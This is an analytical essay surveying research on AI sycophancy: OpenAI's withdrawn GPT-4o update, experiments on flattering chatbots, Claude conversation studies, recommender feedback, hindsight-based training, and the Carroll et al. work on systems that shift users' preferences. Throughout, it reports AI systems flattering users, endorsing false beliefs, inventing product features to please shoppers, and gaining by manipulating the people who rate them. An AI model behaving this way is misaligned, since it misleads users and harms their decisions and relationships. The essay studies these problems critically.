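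OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said the faulty version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

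OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. The first promise is a large concession because it lets a few employees with a bad feeling about a model block it even if many users like it.

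### Judging the launch

The A/B test measured user satisfaction, and by that standard OpenAI was right to launch. Three days later, the launch may have been wrong by the same standard, since user feedback was part of what changed the company's mind. But OpenAI doesn't say how much of the weekend's evidence came from ratings and how much from public criticism. People may have kept clicking the thumbs-up in their own conversations while others complained about the model in public. This uncertainty complicates one possible defense of the user's authority, which is that users corrected the mistake over a weekend, faster than any committee would have.

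The ChatGPT update was faulty by the standard of its design from the first day, because OpenAI had meant it to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, and the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The hands-on testers knew the spec well and were best placed to notice the fault. Their unease was the only evidence before launch that something was wrong, but it was vague, and they might not have been able to tell a manager which rule the model had broken.

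OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone examining the model's inner workings, so someone who wanted to judge it by them would have had little to go on. The mix of rewards was easier to inspect. An engineer who knew that clicks sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that the new signal would weaken the one restraining such replies, had good reason to ask for a sycophancy test. Those concerns would have been grounds to delay the launch, though not yet proof of a fault.

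The update fails most clearly by the role standard, because a friend or counsellor who fuels someone's anger is doing the job badly, however grateful the person is. To see this before launch, somebody had to read conversations about personal troubles and judge whether the replies were good advice. OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health, but it hadn't yet made personal advice in general a priority. So at launch it had numbers only for the standard that the update met.

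### Quarrels and apologies

OpenAI's statements give no figures for how the update affected users. The best-known experiments on such effects are reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another language model judged whether each reply to the advice requests and the harmful-action statements endorsed the action.

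The headline result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the general requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the average gap was 48. The models therefore endorsed about 58% of actions if the gap is relative to the human figure, or about 87% if it is in percentage points. The chart labels each model's bar with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests that the gap is in percentage points and the higher figure is correct.

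Even so, the 87% figure would describe only the replies that explicitly took a side, which for the median model were 885 of the 3,027. The human answers were also unusual because they came from professional advice columnists and the writers of popular Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern when the replies were classified in other ways.

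The models sided with the poster on 51% of the Reddit posts. The human figure was 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the community had found the poster to be in the wrong. According to the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the models had to give only a verdict. A coin toss would have sided with the poster half the time. The result therefore shows that the models judged these quarrels poorly, but the evidence that they lean towards the user comes mainly from the general requests.

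Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In a third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

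| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, with sycophantic replies | Willingness to make amends, with sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

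The researchers also read letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. A warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but labelling it as human or AI made no significant difference to their judgement either.

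Despite all this, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat, they also reported 8 to 9% more trust in the chatbot and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. By the standard of user satisfaction, the sycophantic chatbot was the better product. But user ratings leave out the people on the other side of these quarrels, some of whom deserved an apology.

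In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment compared support with blame, so it can't show how much of the gap came from each. A good adviser would often offer neither support nor blame. The researchers acknowledge in the *Science* article that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval.

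Nobody independently judged who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the critical chatbot could have misled them more than the one that took their side. The live chat does show that a single conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour, and that they prefer the chatbot that takes their side.

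### Three weeks of agreement

A later set of studies used a neutral comparison and followed some people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that also included Cheng and Lee, ran five experiments with 3,075 people in total. They made a November 2024 version of GPT-4o either support the user's views or stay impartial, and used a second step to remove leftover validation from the impartial replies. Two of the studies also included a version that questioned what users said.

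In the first study, 228 people said what support they would want on a personal problem, from either an AI system or someone close to them. They cared much more about getting understanding and reassurance from a person than from an AI system, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second study, 391 people talked to a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and reassurance, but no higher for information.

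In the third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, with standardised differences of 0.18 and 0.26. (A standardised difference divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.)

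The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, whom the researchers recruited to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those with the sycophantic one:

- came closer to treating it as the equal of friends and family when they wanted advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
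- felt more understood by it, and increasingly so, although it remembered nothing from one session to the next;
- reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points out of 7 against 5.70.

They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The drop in social satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered that measure as exploratory rather than as a main outcome, so the result needs confirmation from another study.

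In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users who had one conversation about a dispute with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of a neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that some of the large effects in the *Science* experiments came from the critical replies, which made people more contrite, and not only from the supportive ones.

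In the fifth study, 500 participants had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often credited it with objectivity.

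A company that chose its default by majority vote would pick the sycophantic version, disappointing the 45.4% who preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side. Participants also chose after only three exchanges with each version, which was enough to feel understood but not to learn whether any of the advice was good.

The first and fifth studies pose a problem for anyone who trusts people's choices, because they point to different preferences. In the first, people asked in the abstract looked to friends and family for understanding far more than to AI. In the fifth, people had three chatbots in front of them, and many were drawn to the sycophantic one because they felt understood. A preference theorist might take the first answer as closer to people's considered preference, although those participants hadn't just talked to a sympathetic chatbot, and some might have changed their minds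 for good reasons if they had.

### Ratings before and after regret

Participants in an experiment know that researchers are watching, and they have less at stake than someone who brings a real decision to an assistant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of them. They were looking for three ways in which an assistant could disempower someone:

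- **Beliefs:** the assistant confirms or supplies a distorted picture of reality, for example by agreeing that a user's colleagues are conspiring against him.
- **Value judgements:** the user leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user hands over decisions or words that ought to express his own values, such as a message ending a relationship.

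Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance also found the most sycophancy in conversations about relationships.

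Distortions of belief more often began with an interpretation the user proposed than with something Claude invented. Claude endorsed the interpretation with great confidence, and the user built on the endorsement. In some conversations, there were signs of actual harm. People had acted on false beliefs by ending relationships or sending accusations, and most of them still held those beliefs. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and then came back to say they regretted it because the words hadn't sounded like them.

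The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was still above average where people showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average only where people had acted, or made a value judgement, in a way that seemed out of line with their own values.

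The last group probably gave low ratings because they had noticed something wrong. The researchers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret, so the low ratings partly result from how they sorted the conversations. This limits what the figures can show about which kind of harm is worse, but it doesn't undermine the contrast that matters here, between people who had discovered a problem and people who hadn't.

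Both sides of the debate about user satisfaction can find support in that contrast. Defenders of the user's judgement expect people to punish an assistant that lets them down, and people who regretted what they had done rated it badly. Critics say that users can't penalise an error they don't know about, and people with false beliefs rated it well. Ratings can therefore be fairly good at detecting regret but poor at detecting deception. A company that trained on them would have some incentive to avoid advice that the user sees backfire, but much less to avoid a comforting falsehood that the user never discovers.

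Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if something reveals the error in the meantime. A man who sends a bad message may get a furious answer within the hour. But someone who believes that his colleagues are plotting against him can treat whatever they do next as further proof, and he may be more grateful to the assistant after six months than he was on the first day. The woman with the lunch plan falls between these cases because her accounts will show a loss, but not that the assistant failed to foresee it.

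These findings are uncertain for several reasons. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have clicked the thumbs-up for another part of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. The classifier also made judgements about people's beliefs and values from transcripts alone. Its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because there were only four levels.

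### Users who notice, and users who are glad of it

Many people recognise flattery and dislike it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected posts and comments that 54,014 users wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some merely found the praise at the start of every answer irritating. Others tested for flattery by comparing ChatGPT's answers with those of other models, asking the same question with a different slant, or pretending that their work was someone else's. One start-up founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas and reported that ChatGPT supported all of them.

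That founder could run the lunch plan experiment because he or she already knew which ideas were bad. Most of these tests require knowledge, suspicion or spare time. They also aren't foolproof. One user remembered GPT-4o as objective in April 2025 and too agreeable only after May, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of withdrawing an April update because it flattered users.

Noshin and colleagues searched the forum for words related to sycophancy, which selected people who had something to say about it, so we can't tell from their results how common such vigilance is. Experiments with ordinary participants are less encouraging. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that people called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

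Heavy flattery can still backfire. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust in a very friendly chatbot, apparently because the agreement seemed insincere. The *Science* experiments provide weak evidence of the same effect, since sycophantic replies gained less trust in the chatbot's integrity when their tone was warm. A company that pursued users' approval too hard might therefore lose some of it, and users who noticed the flattery would be doing what defenders of user judgement expect.

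Other users want the affirmation and say it helps them. Noshin and colleagues found that some people with trauma, mental health problems or long isolation sought out supportive replies, and they conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in early 2026, a small group of users protested. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it" (Fortune, 2026).

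A hedonist would count that feeling as a benefit, and it would be odd for anyone else to give it no weight. Comfort isn't always sycophancy. Someone who has just lost a parent may need sympathy more than a balanced assessment. Comfort is harder to judge when it takes the form of agreement, as when a lonely person hears that his family is to blame for everything. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations. But they had no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with users of the neutral chatbot, and they felt no better understood by other people.

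Researchers haven't settled how large the harms are. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a series of experiments that found this effect in conversations about politics. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect after three weeks of personal advice and didn't find it. Sinan Aral's group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubts that the case against sycophancy is complete and is testing how people respond to different amounts of it.

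Much of the evidence also consists of what people say they will do. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would apologise and whether they would use the chatbot again, but didn't check whether they did. Almost all the participants in these experiments were American adults paid to take part. Ibrahim and colleagues found small effects over three weeks, which is a short time in a friendship or a marriage. Those effects could grow over a year or fade as the novelty wears off.

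In *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, researchers at Bocconi, Stanford and Sciences Po plan to have people answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI system's response to most of them, and rate the responses out of five stars. They also plan to vary when participants learn the correct answers, which could show how much people still approve of the assistant after learning it was wrong.

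## Can better feedback repair the measure?

Defenders of user judgement want better feedback than a thumbs-up from someone who hasn't yet acted on the advice. People have been trying to collect it longest for recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show people and in what order. Companies have mostly tuned these systems to clicks, viewing time and other engagement, and have spent years looking for other signals to add.

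### Crisps and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company can make its users worse off even if it cares only about their happiness, because it infers what they want from what they do. They give the example of a party guest who eats most of a bowl of crisps without quite meaning to. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl.

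In their model, two selves share one user, who looks at one item after another. The impulsive self just reaches for the next item. The reflective self cares whether the time is well spent, and it also decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item whatever the reflective self thinks;
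- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more;
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, until it has had enough;
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.

The expected number of items in a session, and the expected net benefit to the reflective self, are then

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

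The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those she went through after she'd had enough. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The reflective self then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| about 83% | 10 | 0 |

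If the items became any harder to put down, the benefit would turn negative and the reflective self would stay away. The company would see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly quit.

Suppose instead that the company improves its content so that nothing tempts the impulsive self and *q* rises to 0.9. Sessions again reach ten items, as in the bottom row of the table, but the net benefit is 10, so session length can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the better content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. They also describe content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to put down. With such content, more engagement helps the user up to a point and then harms her.

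The model partly supports retention as a measure, because the user's reflective self decides whether to come back. But she keeps coming back as long as she gets any net benefit, so a company that maximised her time without losing her would end up in the bottom row.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in a mixed order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted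 to see tweets like it.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but liked its political tweets less than the recent political tweets (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

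The researchers then built each person a third timeline from the ten tweets they said they most wanted. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's and was less partisan, but this was mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated wishes were therefore also biased, in a different direction from their clicks.

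Milli and colleagues found a partial fix. When a person had rated several tweets equally, the researchers favoured those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the researchers chose this tie-breaking rule themselves rather than deriving it from anything the users had said. The analysis was also exploratory and had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement.

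### What platforms learned by asking

Large platforms have surveyed their users for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven of them. Five platforms used surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Only a small fraction of users ever see such a question, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered. Staff from one platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 1 would be perfect. A ranking system that relies on these predictions is therefore still optimising a rough proxy.

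Even rough predictions can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predictions of whether people would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention.

The wording of the question matters a great deal. People seldom give less than four out of five, so YouTube once offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive ratings in between. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, staff chose the standard first and then found a question that would lead users to confirm it.

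Facebook's 2018 redesign of its ranking around "meaningful social interactions" barely changed overall satisfaction. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues say that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They warn against concluding that platforms have no such effects, since the average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large.

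Platforms also score the quality of items, sometimes with paid raters. In two cases, ranking by quality reduced use at first but increased it later. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years.

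Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, with content quality as one of the main exceptions. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring for anyone who runs short A/B tests, but "long-run" here means business outcomes such as the number of daily users. Use can stay at eight items a session in the long run while the user gets less than half the benefit she could have had.

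### Experiments on live feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to test new feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' cooperation. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative replaced political posts with posts that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats.

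Together, the alternative feeds reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. Wellbeing didn't change. The new feeds were a small improvement by the researchers' standard, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a field experiment on X with 1,256 participants, showed that a ranking can raise or lower such hostility by changing how many antagonistic posts people see. Neither experiment ranked posts by user satisfaction. Both show that ranking affects people's attitudes, but they don't show that better feedback would have led a company to choose the better ranking.

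### Rating an assistant after the consequences

An assistant's advice often leads to a decision with a definite result, so it should be easier to find out whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a person who rates advice immediately has to guess its result, and the advice itself influences her guess. The woman rates praise for the lunch plan highly partly because the praise makes her expect a profit.

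Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation lets the rater see some consequences of the assistant's reply before scoring it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might hurt somebody, so a second model simulates what the user would do and how it would turn out. This model works out the facts of the situation without relying on the reply, so the assistant can't improve its score by making the outcome sound better than it is.

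Liang and colleagues tried this mainly in a simulated shop. A customer wants a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot, which has the full list of features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a £500 television scores 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one was £400. Another language model played the customers and judges during training. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three on sale did.

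The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
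| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one gave much worse advice. People judged well once they had the relevant fact, as defenders of user judgement would expect. The method might also work for the lunch plan. A rater who read the reply alongside three months of simulated accounts would see the loss and the assistant's failure to warn of it.

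But no fact can settle whether someone should have forgiven his sister in the way that a specification settles whether a television has 8K resolution. Participants who bought nothing also received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't reflect whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. And the training did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On a standard test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the version trained with hindsight 0.667. The researchers add that decisions with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

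### Help for the rater

Some mistakes take expertise to spot, and an accountant would have noticed the delivery costs without waiting for any accounts. Accountants are too expensive to check millions of replies, so researchers have tried giving ordinary raters an AI critic. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic made fewer of these false reports than the critic did alone.

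Assisted ratings measure whether a reply seems sound to the rater and the critic. A rater with a critic's help would probably have caught the error in the lunch plan, but not the false flight bookings in Williams and colleagues' experiment, unless the critic could read the booking tool's error message. If developers train the critic on raters' approval, it could also learn to sound convincing, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

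Expert help also changes the standard. If an accountant persuades the woman to withdraw her thumbs-up, the new rating is still hers, but it now reflects what accountants think a good appraisal contains.

### Asking people what they want on reflection

Researchers have also tried asking people about their aims before showing them anything. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their values in a questionnaire. The researchers then reordered posts from each person's X feed to favour one of those values and showed the result beside X's engagement-based ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes an interview that prompts people to think through and describe what they want from a feed. The answers should be closer to considered preferences than clicks are. However, to compare the resulting feeds, the researchers asked participants which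 they preferred and whether they approved of each post, so the final test still relied on immediate reactions.

An assistant could do this easily. If the woman had said at the start that she always wanted to hear about errors that would cost her money, her instruction would have ruled out the praise. But few people give such instructions. On most of the platforms at the 2024 workshop, only a few percent of users used the ranking controls. In an internal Meta test, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for most people. Asking people about their values also can't remove a bias they would endorse on reflection, and Twitter users' preference for their own political side may be one.

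### Counting the long run

To keep its promise to weight long-term satisfaction, OpenAI needs a way to measure it. Retention is the easiest measure, but participants in the *Science* experiments said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, so training on retention might well reinforce flattery.

Retaining some users can also disadvantage others. In a four-week experiment on a job-matching platform, *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) tested a ranking that gave more exposure to users who seemed likely to leave. One limitation it lists is that some users with better match scores may get less exposure as a result.

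Asking people every few months whether the assistant has done them good seems better than counting their visits, because it rewards the assistant for helping them rather than for becoming a habit. But months of talking to the assistant may have influenced how they answer.

### When the system can change its judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine what happens when an AI system can change the preferences people use to judge it. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and would score the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100.

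If the system maximises Bob's score over one step, it leaves him alone. The conspiracy theories would bring a total of 0 over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. A system that maximises his score over three or more steps therefore does best by converting him, even if it has no malice or special interest in conspiracies.

The researchers prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, in which the change is predictable and permanent. If the best average score the system can reach after changing the person exceeds the best it can reach without changing her by any fixed margin, then changing her is the best strategy over a long enough period, because the initial loss happens once and the gain recurs at every step. Suppose the assistant loses 20 points of satisfaction in awkward early conversations while getting the woman used to praise, then gains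 one extra point a week. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction over ten weeks would leave her tastes alone, but one trained to maximise it over a year would change them and come out about 30 points ahead.

This complicates the proposal to look further ahead, though doing so does help in some cases. Carroll and colleagues also model clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes people distrust the site later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. That fits what YouTube found with its tabloid-style videos. So a longer period discourages influence that people come to resent and encourages influence that they come to like, which includes both a good education and a growing appetite for flattery.

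### Whose preferences count?

If a person's preferences change, a developer has to choose which of them the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each. These are six of them:

| Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making Bob easier to please |
| The person at the end | Every earlier objection drops out |
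| The person at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as he would have become without the system | The system can't be credited with improving on that, and may still do harm |
| One version of the person that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to declare it |
| Every version he could become | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |

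One of the other two answers forbids the system to alter the natural course of a person's preferences, which can also leave it with almost nothing to do. The other has the system look only one step ahead, and the clickbait case shows what is wrong with that.

The preferences a user had before using a system can be a poor standard for judging it, even though the system hasn't yet influenced them. A therapy chatbot that served a new patient's initial preferences might encourage the habits of thought that brought him to therapy. In another case, based on Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he had come to hate it.

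More data can't settle the choice. The difficulty remains even though the researchers assume in their analysis that the developer already knows what every version of the person wants and how each version turns into the next. More ratings from the woman would make it clearer that she wanted criticism in January and wants praise in December, but they wouldn't show which the assistant ought to give her.

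The pattern of the ratings would not help either, because the same numbers can describe a good change or a bad one. A child who hates her first piano lessons and later loves playing could give scores that run from −100 to +100, just as Bob's did. Yet most people would approve of the piano teacher and object to the system that converted Bob. They are judging what the person changed into and how it happened, and the scores show neither. Choosing between an earlier and a later self therefore depends on a view about which changes are good or legitimate. A company that trains on the latest ratings has also made that choice, in favour of the later self.

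### What defenders of feedback can say

The best answer starts by separating mistakes from changes of taste. The people in the simulated shop learned a fact, and their ratings then matched their interests, though their taste in televisions hadn't changed. The lunch plan, the false bookings and the wrong answers that convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators are cases of the same kind. If most of the harm comes from missing facts, hindsight and expert help could remove most of it without a theory of changing selves. The shop experiment is good evidence that this can work where the facts are clear, but nobody has measured how much of the harm from real assistants comes from missing facts.

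Defenders can add that rival standards have the same problem. A good teacher changes what her pupils enjoy, and the norms of teaching don't specify which changes are legitimate either. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of legitimate change, and are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could too. Attempts to shift people's general attitudes by changing their feeds have also had small effects, which suggests that people may be harder to change than Bob. But a feed doesn't hold conversations with its reader or keep a record of what they are ashamed of, so the comparison with assistants is weak.

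A company can also collect long-term ratings without training on them, so that training doesn't directly reward the assistant for swaying the people who give them. If the company used the ratings to choose between finished models, it would still somewhat favor models that sway raters, though much less than reinforcement learning would.

The company could also test directly whether using the assistant changes people's taste. It could randomly assign some people to use the assistant for a year and others to wait, then have both groups rate the same replies to other people's questions. If the first group liked replies that the second found fawning, the company would know that a year with the assistant had changed what people approve of. The company or someone else would still have to decide whether the change was for the better.

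## Who may set the standard?

A developer that decides which of its users' tastes should count exercises authority over them. OpenAI exercised this authority in February 2026 over the people who still used GPT-4o. It announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models now offered what people had valued in GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

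OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, in August 2025, and restored it within days for paying customers after they protested. The company says these customers needed time to move their projects to another model and liked GPT-4o's warmth. It says it used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets people choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

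The 0.1% figure probably understates how much GPT-4o appealed to people who could choose it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. But after August, OpenAI offered the model only to paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select GPT-4o, because another model was the default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that since September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

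A petition to bring back GPT-4o, circulating since 2025, had 21,900 signatures by mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% a call for access to the model, and about 1% a request for compensation or similar redress. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its work. Posts with a protest hashtag also leave out everyone who was content with the change.

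An earlier study, Lai's (2026) *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, relied on human readers to examine 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. People who called the change forced or imposed were the most likely to talk about rights (52% of posts, compared with 15% of those with little or no such language), but only 31 posts used such strong language. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate.

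A control for warmth may not replace what these people lost. In the experiments on quarrels, agreement, not warmth, changed people's judgement. A company could therefore offer warmth alone, and some users would notice that the agreement was missing. The replacements were also short-lived. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

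### Autonomy and welfare

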